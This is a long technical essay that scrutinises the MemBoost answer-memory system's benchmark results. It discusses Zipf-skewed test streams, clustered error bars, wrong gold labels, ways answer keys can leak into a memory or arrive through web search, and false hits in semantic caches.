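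Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed the effect more clearly in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by using invented facts. They created 100 artificial experts, each right about only 20% of the facts and wrong at random about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' statements answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. About 20 of the 100 experts gave the right answer to a given question, and the wrong answers were so scattered that none was nearly as common. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

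A memory filled by one large model lacks most of this diversity. It usually holds one answer per question, and when the large model misunderstands something, its other answers will tend to repeat the mistake. Abreu and colleagues point out that people also share misconceptions. They describe a second way a model can beat the experts it learns from, in which experts write mostly about what they know and the model learns whom to follow on each topic. A memory could use this if several large models with different strengths filled it.

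Later training results also suggest that a student needs more than copies of stronger models' answers. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter programming model to imitate stronger models' solutions lowered its score from 76.7% to between 69.3% and 74.0%, depending on the teacher. On competition problems, training on all the teachers' solutions lowered the score from 5.9% to 2.9%, while rewarding the student's own solutions when they passed a check raised it to 7.4%. The competition percentages would fit a test of 68 problems, on which the rise from 5.9% to 7.4% is one problem.

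A student model sometimes outperforms its teacher. In *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026), three of four students did better than the stronger version of themselves that guided their training. One scored 36.2% in mathematics, against its teacher's 35.3%. The paper tentatively suggests that this happened because the method let the students explore instead of only copying. Replay doesn't allow exploration, because it returns the stored answer unchanged.

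### When the small model overrules the stored answer

The third way past the ceiling is for the small model to change some of the answers it reads. Of the three, only this one works when the large model's answers never vary.

Let P be the large model's accuracy. Let g be the share of wrong stored answers that the small model fixes, and l the share of right ones that it spoils. Then

system accuracy = P + (1 − P)·g − P·l

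The system beats the large model when the gains exceed the losses, which requires g/l > P/(1 − P). This gets harder as the large model's accuracy rises. At 50% accuracy, the small model only has to fix errors at a higher rate than it introduces them. At 85%, the large model's accuracy on MemBoost's most repetitive stream, the small model must fix errors at more than 5.7 times the rate at which it introduces them.

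To produce MemBoost's 2.4-point lead on that stream, Qwen3.5-2B would have had to fix 16% of the large model's wrong answers if it spoiled none of the right ones, 27% if it spoiled 2% of the right ones, and 44% if it spoiled 5%. By itself, Qwen3.5-2B failed on most of these requests, and it probably did worse still on the questions the large model got wrong. So routinely redoing the calculations would almost certainly have lowered the score.

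A few well-placed changes are more plausible, such as correcting the answer to one popular question or supplying a missing letter. Supplying a letter counts as a fix here and is unlikely to spoil a correct answer. Neither explains why the other two small models didn't do the same.

The benefit of letting the small model overrule the large one depends on how well the small model does on the questions the large model misses, whatever its overall score. If the two models' errors were unrelated, Qwen3.5-2B would be right on 37.1% of the 15% of questions that the large model gets wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would gain 5.6 points. In practice, models tend to fail on the same questions. Iyengar compared how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B solve each MATH problem and found a correlation of 0.80.

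Even when the errors differ, the system needs a way to pick the right answer. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs* (Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of running the same model: answering directly, reasoning at length first, and skipping or repeating some of the model's internal layers. On general exam questions, reasoning had the highest average accuracy, at 69.2% across seven models, but at least one of the three methods was right on 81.6% of questions.

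Choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability beat all three methods on four of the seven models, but it averaged only 69.6%. It failed where confidence was uninformative, as in two Gemma models whose confidence was almost always close to 100%. A more cautious rule kept the reasoned answer unless the model's confidence in another was higher by a set margin, and it reached 71.2%. In the experiment by Štefánik and colleagues, this rule captured about a sixth of what a perfect choice would have gained. A small model could likewise keep a stored answer unless it had much higher confidence in an alternative.

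## How much do a few popular questions decide the score?

If Qwen3.5-2B does overrule some stored answers, a single good correction could be worth a lot, because MemBoost's streams repeat some questions hundreds of times. Its value depends on the question's share of the requests. At popularity rank k, that share is

w_k = (1/k^α) / (1 + 1/2^α + … + 1/768^α)

The sum in the denominator is about 14.45 at α = 0.8, 5.44 at α = 1.1 and 2.93 at α = 1.4. The top question's numerator is 1, so its share is 1 divided by that sum.

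The same shares determine the expected number of repeats. The probability that a question with share w never appears in the 5,000 requests is (1 − w)^5000, so the expected number of different questions in the stream is the sum of 1 − (1 − w_k)^5000 over all 768 questions. The rest of the 5,000 requests are repeats.

| | α = 0.8 | α = 1.1 | α = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions that appear | 718 | 572 | 346 |
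| Requests that are repeats | 85.6% | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| Share of the most popular question | 6.9% | 18.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of the ten most popular | 25% | 49% | 73% |
| Effective number of questions | 93 | 20 | 7 |

At α = 1.4, more than half of the 768 questions never come up, while the most popular one arrives about 1,700 times.

The last row uses a formula from survey statistics. The *effective number of questions* is the number of equally weighted questions that would carry as much information as an unequally weighted set:

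effective number = (Σw)² / Σw²

Dividing 1 by the sum of the questions' squared shares of the weight would give 768 if all 768 questions had the same weight, and 1 if one question had all of it. At α = 1.4, the sum is about 0.145 and the result is 6.9, so a score from this stream is about as informative as a score from a seven-question exam.

Suppose a model can answer 75% of the 768 questions. If we repeatedly shuffle which questions are popular, the standard deviation of the model's score is roughly √(p(1 − p) / effective number), with p = 0.75. This is about 4 percentage points at α = 0.8, 10 at α = 1.1 and 16 at α = 1.4.

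### Why one model's score falls while another's rises

As α grows, Qwen3.5-2B alone drops from 50.0% to 37.1% and the large model climbs from 76.4% to 85.0%, because the most popular questions happen to suit the large model. The top question may account for most of this. Suppose that Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B answer it correctly, that the other two models don't, and that each model's accuracy on all the remaining requests stays where it was at α = 0.8. The score at any α is then

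score = w_1 · (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − w_1) · accuracy on the rest

If Qwen3.5-2B gets no credit for the most popular question, its 50.0% score at α = 0.8 means it scores 53.7% on the rest. At α = 1.4, the rest make up only 65.9% of requests, so the same accuracy on them would give an overall score of 35.4%.

| Model alone | α = 1.1, calculated | α = 1.1, reported | α = 1.4, calculated | α = 1.4, reported |
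|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 79.3 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.6 | 75.6 | 82.0 | 80.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 47.2 | 46.4 | 38.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 43.8 | 43.5 | 35.4 | 37.1 |

All eight calculated scores are within about two points of the reported ones. The calculation assumes that the same question is the most common in all three streams, which Köster and colleagues don't state, and a few of the most common questions together could produce the same pattern. Still, one multiple-choice question is enough to make a 3-billion-parameter model look 16 points worse and a 14-billion-parameter model look 7 points better.

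### The lead, measured in questions

By the same arithmetic, one question could account for MemBoost's lead over the large model. At α = 1.4, the lead is 2.4 points, or about 120 requests. The question at rank 6 has 2.8% of the requests (about 139), and the one at rank 7 has 2.2% (about 112). The system with Qwen3.5-2B would therefore have about the same lead if it got one of these questions right where the large model got it wrong, and the two tied on all the others. At α = 1.1, the lead of 1.9 points matches the share of requests for the question at rank 8. At α = 0.8, the lead of 0.3 points matches the share for a question at about rank 50.

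One question can't have all those ranks, but one question plus a small, steady loss can fit the three leads. Suppose only MemBoost gets the question at rank 6 right, and on requests outside the top ten it gets 1.8% wrong that the large model would have got right. The gain from the one question is 1.7, 2.6 and 2.8 points in the three streams. The loss shrinks as α rises, because fewer requests fall outside the top ten. The resulting leads are about 0.3, 1.6 and 2.3 points, compared with the 0.3, 1.9 and 2.4 that the paper reports. Two adjustable numbers can fit three results fairly easily, so the match is not evidence that this happened. But it would explain why the lead grows with repetition, and why the other two small models show no lead, since they would only have had to leave that one stored answer unchanged.

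### 5,000 requests are not 5,000 observations

If the 5,000 requests were independent questions, the 2.4-point lead would normally be convincing. The usual check is the *standard error*, the typical amount by which a score would change if the test had used other questions of the same kind. A lead of less than about two standard errors is unremarkable. For a score p on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 5,000, this gives about 0.5 points for each system and 0.7 for the difference between them, so the lead would be 3.5 standard errors.

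That calculation treats the two systems as if they had answered different questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts one system's score from the other's on each question and computes the standard error from those differences. If both systems score worse on the same questions, the shared difficulty cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) calculates the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired test can distinguish two typical models if their scores differ by 11 points. Pairing reduces the required difference to 8 points, and averaging several answers per problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

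Pairing alone makes the MemBoost lead look even safer. If the two systems disagree on only the 120 requests that make up the lead, the paired standard error is 0.22 points, so the lead equals 11 standard errors.

The mistake is counting every request separately in n. All 120 requests may be the same question, and because both systems run at temperature 0, the repeats add no information. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers to a question in this way and recommends *clustered standard errors*, which group related answers and account for how similar they are. The effect can be large even on ordinary exams. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

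For MemBoost, each question is a cluster. Let w_c be the share of requests that question c receives, d_c the average difference between the systems on that question (1 if only MemBoost is right every time, −1 if only the large model is) and d the overall lead. Miller's paired and clustered formula then becomes

standard error = √( Σ w_c² · (d_c − d)² )

If one question with 2.4% of the requests accounts for the whole lead, the standard error is 2.5 points and the lead is less than one standard error. If the lead came instead from 60 questions with two extra correct answers each, the standard error would be about 1 point and the lead about 2.5 standard errors. The published scores would be the same in both cases.

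Longer streams wouldn't help either. With 50,000 requests drawn in the same way, the naive standard error would shrink by two thirds, but the effective number of questions would still be 7. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, describes a similar problem when one language model grades another's answers. Grading more answers narrows the usual error bars but doesn't remove the error from the choice of grader, so the true value falls outside those bars more often.

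Temperature 0 also makes the swings bigger. A model that would otherwise get a popular question right 60% of the time gets it right every time or never, so the score gets all of the question's weight or none of it. Miller gives a true/false example in which going from temperature 1 to temperature 0 triples the variance between questions, and advises against lowering the temperature just to steady a score.

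### Redrawing the popular questions

Clustered errors become less reliable when there are few clusters, which matters here because seven questions carry most of the information. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of a school maths problem by changing the names and numbers in a template. A small maths model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Ordinary 95% error bars stayed the same width, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which works much like clustering, raised that to 85%. On programming tasks from two software projects, resampling whole projects gave error bars that contained the true score 53% of the time. With a single project the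 method never worked, because there was no other project to compare it with.

Survey statisticians summarise the damage with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Here m is the number of items per group and ρ measures how alike the items in a group are, from 0 to 1. Versions of a GSM-Symbolic template have a ρ of about 0.74. For exact copies of a question answered at temperature 0, ρ is 1 and the design effect is m, so a hundred copies count as one question.

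Qiu recommends estimating the variation between groups from data outside the test. Köster and colleagues could do this with little computation. They could run each model once over all 768 questions, record which answers were right, and then shuffle the popularity ranks thousands of times without calling a model again. This would show how much each model's score depends on which questions happen to be popular. MemBoost needs more work because its memory has to refill for every shuffle, but the large model's answers are already recorded, so only the small model has to run. If MemBoost still led in nearly every shuffle, its lead would not be an accident of which questions were popular, whereas leading in only about half would indicate no real advantage.

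Two other projects follow the same principle. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, keeping all paraphrases of a question together. A memory test with reworded requests would need to do the same. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles paired comparisons and repeated answers to the same item.

### When the gold label is wrong

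None of these methods detects a wrong gold label, because every copy of the question has the same label. In a Zipf stream, a wrong label on a popular question can take several points from a model that answers correctly and give them to a model whose wrong answer matches the label.

The older MMLU has the best-studied labels. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of its questions contain errors, with Business Ethics among the worst subjects. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched the resulting corrections to 5,984 questions and found 6.25% flagged. The rate was lower in science and technology subjects (4.70%) than in the others (6.98%). MMLU-Pro kept some of MMLU's business questions.

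We can't safely assume those rates apply to MMLU-Pro, as *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) also points out. MMLU-Pro went through two rounds of expert review, and Wang and colleagues attributed only 2% of the GPT-4o mistakes they analysed to wrong labels. GPT-4o got 27.4% of the exam wrong, so that is about 0.5% of all questions. Vals AI, a company that tests models, recorded a best score of 92.38%, by Claude Fable 5.1, in September 2026, before it retired the exam as saturated. That model disagreed with the labels on 7.6% of questions, and some of those disagreements must be its own errors. Unless strong models often reproduce the wrong labels, the true rate of wrong labels is probably between 0.5% and 7%. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, confirm that some MMLU-Pro labels are wrong and that later benchmarks have copied them, but don't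 give a rate.

At α = 1.4, the ten most popular questions account for 73% of the score. The chance that at least one of them has a wrong label is about 5% if the error rate is 0.5%, and about 49% if it is 6.5%. Somebody could check all ten labels by hand in an afternoon.

Label errors can change small leads on ordinary exams as well. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 medical exam questions, and 125 of its objections held up on a second check. Removing those questions raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro had tied at 86.83%, but after the removal Flash led 89.87% to 89.56%. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* removed 140 questions on which the models agreed on an answer that differed from the label, and the average gap between the two methods it compared grew from 4.1 to 4.4 points. A shift of 0.3 points is as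 large as MemBoost's lead at α = 0.8, but it is too small to explain the other two leads unless a popular question is involved.

### How repetitive is real traffic?

Köster and colleagues can fairly reply that users do repeat questions. A test in which every question appears once would hide the benefit a memory is meant to provide. It is reasonable for the test to include repeats, but the amount needs some support from real traffic data.

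Liu and colleagues cite weak evidence for their figures of 18% exact duplicates and another 47% similar requests. They take the figures from a page by a firm called Novalogiq. The page has the same title as *Why your LLM bill is exploding*, a January 2026 guest post on VentureBeat by the software engineer Sreenivasa Reddy Hulebeedu Reddy. The post covers 100,000 queries at one unnamed company. Its examples concern refunds and cancelled orders, so the queries seem to come from a shop's customer service, where repetition should be high.

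The post doesn't explain how Reddy sorted the queries into groups. It also gives 18% both as the share of redundant calls that exact matching caught and as the share of all queries. After three months the memory answered 67% of requests, slightly more than the 65% that Reddy counts as duplicate or similar. An engineer's figures for one system are useful, but they don't establish a general rate for language-model traffic.

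Liu and colleagues cite other figures that aren't much better supported. One, that 40% of customer support tickets are repetitive, comes from a 2018 press release about a survey of customer service managers. Another comes from a study of home assistants in which about 30% of requests were identical or similar.

Even the least repetitive MemBoost stream has nearly five times as many exact duplicates as Reddy's log. The kind of repetition also differs, because most of the repeats Reddy counted were reworded questions. Köster and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that real queries are often similar in meaning but worded differently.

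A repeat rate is also a poor measure of how concentrated requests are on a few questions. If 5,000 requests consisted of 2,500 questions each asked twice, half the requests would be repeats, but the effective number of questions would still be 2,500. Reddy's post doesn't give the share of the most popular query, so nobody can work out the effective number for that log or which α would match it.

The weighted score is the right one for a company with its own log. If a third of a shop's customers ask how to return a parcel, that answer should count for a third of the score, and it doesn't matter to the shop that the score depends on few questions. Sida Wang makes the same exception for tests with a known, fixed set of questions, such as a driving theory test, where the only noise that matters comes from variation in the model's answers. But a random draw, not customers, chose the popular questions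 in MemBoost's streams, and another draw could have picked seven questions on which Qwen3.5-2B's system came second.

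## How can correct answers leak into the memory?

If one popular question can produce MemBoost's lead, so can one gold label that gets into the memory. *Label leakage* is any path by which information from the gold labels reaches the system before scoring. It can be hard to spot, because a correct stored answer looks the same whether the large model worked it out or a script copied it from the answer key.

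### Gold labels stored with the question

In the simplest case, GPT-4o answers C to the question about Ms. Chen's loan, the benchmark marks that wrong, and a script then saves the gold label, J, to the memory. The system loses a point on the first request but gains one on every repeat, because the small model only has to copy the saved letter.

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three collections of factual questions. Each has a training part, whose answers developers may use freely, and a test part. No question appears word for word in both. But when annotators checked 1,000 test questions from each collection, they found that 28% to 34% had a paraphrase in the training part with the same answer, which a model could copy. For example, one test question asks who played Pink in "Pink Floyd The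 Wall", and a training question asks who played Pink in the movie "The Wall". Of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two.

The table gives accuracy in percent on Natural Questions, a collection of real search-engine queries.

| System | All test questions | Paraphrase in training part | Only the answer in training part | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, which reads Wikipedia passages | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
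| T5-11B, without documents | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, without documents | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup of the closest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The lookup program only repeats stored gold labels, returning the answer to the most similar training question. Yet it does about as well as BART, a language model trained on the same questions. It beat BART by 2.2 points on TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and lost by one point on the third collection. On questions that don't overlap with the training set, it gets nothing right, while FiD still answers about a third of them correctly.

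Developers are allowed to use training answers, but the total score misleads readers who take it as a measure of how well a system answers new questions.

### Predicting the questions instead

A memory can also do well on a test without containing any of the test's labels, if its builders guess what the questions will be. Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *PAQ*, built a store of 65 million question-answer pairs from Wikipedia. One model picked passages that people were likely to ask about, another picked possible answers in them, and a third wrote a question for each answer. A version of FiD then tried to answer each question without knowing which passage it came from. They dropped the pair if FiD's answer disagreed with the original, which removed about three quarters of the generated questions.

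That check used no test labels. In a trial with one batch of generated questions, accuracy was 30.6% without any filter and 44.3% with that check.

RePAQ, the program that answers from the store, looks up similar questions and returns the answer to the best match. It scored 47.7% on Natural Questions, while the FiD version that had checked the store scored 46.1%, so an early memory beat the model that checked it by about 58 of 3,610 questions. Lewis, Wu and colleagues suggest that some generated questions were clearer than the test questions. FiD could answer the clear version and approve the pair, and RePAQ could then match a vaguer test question to it. The stored answers came from easier conditions than the test, as they do when they are written under a better prompt.

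RePAQ's store also included the training questions with their gold answers, which helps explain its 73.5% score on test questions that paraphrase a training question. But it also scored 26.0% on questions with no overlap, where plain lookup had scored zero, so the generated question-answer pairs contributed too. About 9% of the test questions matched a generated question word for word. This isn't leakage, because the models that wrote the questions worked from Wikipedia and training data, and predicting users' questions would be useful in a real service.

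Lewis, Wu and colleagues also had a larger FiD model answer the questions RePAQ was unsure about. The combination scored 52.3% on Natural Questions, against 51.4% for the FiD model alone, and ran about twice as fast. On TriviaQA it scored slightly lower, 67.3% against 67.6%.

*QA Is the New KR* (2022) describes QAMAT, a successor that outperforms RePAQ and can also answer questions that require several facts. To cover less popular subjects, *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (2023) generated questions from all 21 million passages of a Wikipedia copy, about twice as many as PAQ used.

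### A check that decides what stays

A script can leak gold labels into the memory without copying them, by storing an entry only if GPT-4o's answer matches the label. For Ms. Chen's loan, it discards C but keeps J if GPT-4o gives that answer on a later request. Every letter in the memory is then a gold label, although GPT-4o wrote all of them. This is the perfect filter from the earlier arithmetic, and it helps only when the large model's answers vary.

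The memory that Kim and colleagues built has such a filter, which keeps only GPT-5-mini's successful runs. On AppWorld, a run succeeds if it passes tests that check the simulated apps' databases, and the same tests score the small models.

Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, give an idea of how much a filter like this helps. They ran models through sequences of tasks and let them consult similar past attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 59% of the ALFWorld household chores in the main experiment, but only 25% when the memory also kept failed attempts. Keeping failures doesn't always hurt, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 74% to 76% on the same chores, but its score on a set of simulated science experiments fell from 46% to 27%.

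### Right or wrong after every answer

Some benchmarks reveal whether each answer is correct during the test. *StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) presents items one at a time and returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest successful method saves only the answers that scored 1 and shows the model a few from similar items with each new item.

The gains from adding a memory varied a lot. On DDXPlus, where the model reads a patient's symptoms and picks one of 49 diagnoses, three inexpensive models averaged 52.9% without a memory and 70.6% with one. On HotpotQA, where each question requires combining several documents, the average rose from 48.5% to 54.8%, but it was already 53.1% with a handful of fixed worked examples. Saving wrong answers, even with a note that they were wrong, sometimes made the models do worse than they did without a memory.

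On DDXPlus, a confirmed diagnosis for one patient helps with another who has similar symptoms. Every patient appears only once, so the gain doesn't come from repeating a stored answer for the same patient. Still, each feedback score of 1 reveals a gold label, which the comparison without memory doesn't receive.

If a model never diagnoses a disease correctly, it saves no examples of that disease. Wu, Tam and colleagues got around this by letting the three models take turns and share one memory. One was good at recognising chronic rhinosinusitis, for instance, and another at recognising ordinary upper respiratory infections. Together they scored 83.5%, while the best single model using its own memory scored about 76%.

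On DDXPlus, three cheap models that saved confirmed answers beat GPT-4o, a much stronger model, by 13 points. But GPT-4o, which scored 70.6%, had no memory and received no feedback in that comparison. When it also saved its own confirmed answers, it scored 92.0%, higher than the three cheap models.

Feedback seems to help much less on exams like MMLU-Pro when no question repeats. Wei and colleagues tested three MMLU-Pro subjects, giving a right-or-wrong signal after each answer. With simple retrieval of past attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained one to four points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gained three in philosophy, lost three in engineering and stayed level in economics. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Claude rose from 55% to 70% while Gemini fell from 48% to 42%. Knowing the answer to one calculation is little help with the next. If the same questions came back, as they do in MemBoost,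 this signal could help far more.

### Feedback that a real service would have

Some such signals are legitimate because a service also receives them in ordinary use. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some write back to say what was wrong. A programmer's existing tests show whether new code works. A service that learns from these signals is doing what its owner wants, and a benchmark that withheld them would understate its performance.

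A signal counts as leakage if the deployed service wouldn't have it. Ms. Chen might correct an interest rate of 15.2% if her contract says 14.4%. A student who asks the same question for homework probably can't correct it, and may well click thumbs-up on a wrong answer that looks reasonable. The tests in AppWorld are harder to classify. A company that automates errands may be able to check that a payment went through, but it usually won't have a prewritten description of the correct final state of every database.

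Benchmarks compute their feedback from the gold labels, so it always agrees with the score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is noisier and depends more on context. If user clicks determine which answers are stored, some wrong but popular answers will be stored and replayed.

The difference between ordinary learning and a leak also depends on when an answer is scored. StreamBench scores each answer before the feedback arrives, so the first attempt at an item is a fair test. If the item returns after a user has corrected the answer, getting it right is a legitimate success for the service's memory, but it isn't evidence that the small model can solve the problem.

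### Question numbers as a shortcut

Benchmark questions, unlike real requests, usually have an identification number. In MMLU-Pro, number 799 identifies the row that contains Ms. Chen's question, its ten options and its gold label, J. A program that uses this number to fetch the row may load the label along with the question.

The number can distort a test even if the system can't access the label. A system that looks up entries by number recognises every repeat and never confuses two similar loans. Its accuracy still can't exceed the replay ceiling, but it avoids the false hits that a search by meaning would produce, so its results would look better than they would with real users.

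MemBoost stores the dataset's question number with each entry. Köster and colleagues say the search compares meanings, and the number may be stored only for bookkeeping. Without the code, a reader can't confirm that the search ignores the number.

### Answers on the open web

When a model can search the web, the web becomes part of its memory, including pages that list benchmark answers. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found that models copied answers from pages that contained the test question. They call this search-time contamination, to distinguish it from the older problem of test questions in the training data. The workshop version of the paper covers three benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. For about 3% of the questions, the models found the dataset with its correct answers on Hugging Face,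 a site where researchers share data. Accuracy on those questions fell after Han and colleagues blocked the site.

If only 3% of questions are affected, copying can add at most three points to the overall score. That is a small problem for most comparisons, but three points is more than MemBoost's lead. Blocking Hugging Face also doesn't remove copies from other websites.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, also looked for those copies, using six medical benchmarks and mainly Tongyi Deep Research, an open system that searches the web and reads pages before answering. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the system found a page with the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%). On the newer and harder benchmarks, it found one for only 1% to 3% of questions.

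Finding the answer made Tongyi much more accurate on the MedMCQA questions. Its provisional answer was right 19% of the time at the step before the discovery and 79% at the step after. The 19% understates its ability, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues counted a step with no provisional answer as wrong. The 79% is lower than the final accuracy of about 95% because some websites list the options in a different order, which led Tongyi to choose the wrong letter at first and correct it a step or two later.

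Turning on web search raised the MedMCQA score from 72.5% to 87.3%. If the 507 questions were of average difficulty, about 5 of those 15 points came from the ones with a leaked answer:

(507 / 2,089) × (94.9 − 72.5) ≈ 5.4 points

The remaining points could come from honest research, or from leaks that the detection method missed.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The 4% figure appears to be the difference between Tongyi's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those where the search results included no benchmark-related pages (20.8%). But Tongyi found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which could raise its score by two points at most. Some of the difference may arise because the questions without such pages are harder.

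Seeing the answers doesn't always change a model's score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. A model that can already answer nearly every question has little to gain from seeing the answers, while a small model could gain a lot.

Write-back makes this kind of leak last longer. If a large model finds the correct answer, J, on a homework site, the service saves J as the large model's own answer, and the small model can copy it without web access. Auditing the small model would reveal nothing suspicious. MMLU-Pro is exposed to this risk because many of its business questions came from a website of solved problems.

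### Did labels leak into MemBoost?

In the most extreme case of leakage, the system would have saved the gold label after each question's first appearance, and the small model would have copied it on every repeat, so all repeats would be correct. The large model would answer the first appearances, and 75% is a reasonable guess for its accuracy on those.

| | α = 0.8 | α = 1.1 | α = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
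| Share of first appearances | 14.4% | 11.4% | 6.9% |
| Expected score with stored gold labels | 96.4% | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| MemBoost with Qwen3.5-2B | 76.7% | 81.8% | 87.4% |
| Large model alone | 76.4% | 79.9% | 85.0% |

The guess has little effect on the expected scores, which would still be between 93% and 97% if accuracy on first appearances were 50%. MemBoost's actual scores are about 11 to 20 points below the expected scores in the table.

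This calculation could miss a leak if the small model often ignored the memory. That is unlikely for Ministral-3-3B, which scored 38.2% by itself at α = 1.4 and 85.0% with the memory, the same score as the large model. It must have used the large model's answers for most requests, and those answers evidently included the large model's mistakes, which is good evidence against large-scale leakage.

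Checking answers for correctness before saving them can't explain much either, because at temperature 0 the large model would mostly repeat its mistakes. Köster and colleagues define a quality signal based on the true answers, but they use it to state the system's goal, not to choose what to save.

A small leak is much harder to rule out. At α = 1.4, storing every gold label would have beaten the large model by 13.3 points, and MemBoost's lead is 2.4 points, or 18% of that. The share is 11% at α = 1.1 and under 2% at α = 0.8. One leaked label on a fairly popular question could account for most of the lead. The label might have come from the unspecified "auxiliary knowledge" in the memory, for example if that included pages from the website where many of the questions originated.

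A filter could also have helped on one question if the large model's answer to it varied slightly between requests. The first correct answer would have stayed in the memory, and the system would have replayed it hundreds of times.

Like the other explanations, these two possibilities don't easily explain why only the system with Qwen3.5-2B came out ahead. A label in shared background material should also have helped Ministral and Qwen3-4B, unless they didn't use it. A filter based on gold labels should have worked the same way with any small model.

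The log behind the paper's curve of memory use could settle whether a correctness filter was used. If there was a filter and the large model always gave the same answer to a given question, the questions it gets wrong would never enter the memory. At α = 1.4, those questions make up 15% of requests, so the share answered from memory could not stay above 85%. Without a filter, that share could end above 93%, because at least 93% of late requests are repeats.

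## What happens when the stored question is only similar to the new one?

Nearly all of MemBoost's hits could be exact repeats, but in Reddy's log of customer queries, requests that only resembled an earlier one far outnumbered exact duplicates. To save much money on such traffic, a memory has to reuse answers for near matches too. Some of these will be false hits, where a correct answer to the stored question is wrong for the new one.

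### One number, one "not"

Suppose Ms. Chen's question returns with 150 dollars down instead of 50 and nothing else changed. She now borrows 1,500 dollars and pays 340 in charges, and the textbook formula gives

rate = (2 × 12 × 340) / (1,500 × 25) = 0.218

The answer changes from 14.4% to 21.8%, but the question's embedding barely changes because it is still about financing the same used car. Negation causes the same problem. "Which of these is a current liability?" and "Which of these is not a current liability?" differ only by the word "not", but no option can be right for both.

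*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) distinguishes the similarity between two questions from validity, which depends on whether the stored answer fits the new question. If the memory wrongly lists the Matterhorn as the tallest mountain in the Alps, an identical new question has a similarity of 1, but reusing the stored answer is still invalid.

In a small test in *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026), a similarity threshold failed to reject any of 146 questions that resembled a stored one but needed a different answer. These included 30 questions reversed by a negation and 62 that named a different entity. The system's further checks rejected all 146 and still accepted 47 of 54 true paraphrases. The test questions were built from hand-picked seeds meant to cause confusion, so ordinary traffic should contain fewer like them.

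Better measures of similarity help a little. In *MVR-cache*, Noshad, Zheng and Wu (2026) describe two reviews of crime dramas, one positive and one negative, that an ordinary embedding matches because they share a topic. Their system splits each text into segments and compares the segments, so it can match praise with praise. It raised the hit rate by up to 37% at the same error limit. Total running time fell by only 0.2% to 6% across four datasets, because calls to the large model still took most of the time.

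### Moving the threshold

A service can also require a closer match. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) measured what a service loses by doing so, using 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 web searches. Both datasets come with groups of questions that share an answer, and a hit counts as wrong if the stored answer belongs to a different group. The table gives percentages of all requests.

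| Threshold | Chat: hits | Chat: wrong hits | Search: hits | Search: wrong hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7 | 11.4 | 85.6 | 34.3 |
| 0.97 | 72.8 | 5.2 | 28.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 36.1 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 1.4 |

With the loosest similarity threshold, the system answers most web searches from memory, but 40% of those answers belong to a different question. The strictest threshold removes seven eighths of these hits, and about 13% of the rest are still wrong. The problem is worse for short searches than for chat prompts because searches have fewer words to tell them apart.

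In the chat columns, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halves the hits but, oddly, leaves the share that are wrong at about 7%. Faulty labels probably explain this. When people checked near-identical pairs without knowing the labels, they judged about 80% of the answers labeled wrong between 0.97 and 0.99 to be reusable. The true error rates at strict thresholds are therefore lower than the table shows.

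A threshold that works for one embedding model or one kind of traffic may fail for another, so MemBoost's 0.95 and TweakLLM's 0.7 are not directly comparable. Cheema and colleagues tested a plain cache on pairs of questions from Quora. With a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of its hits were wrong. At 0.97, that fell to 3%, but the cache matched only about a fifth of the true duplicates.

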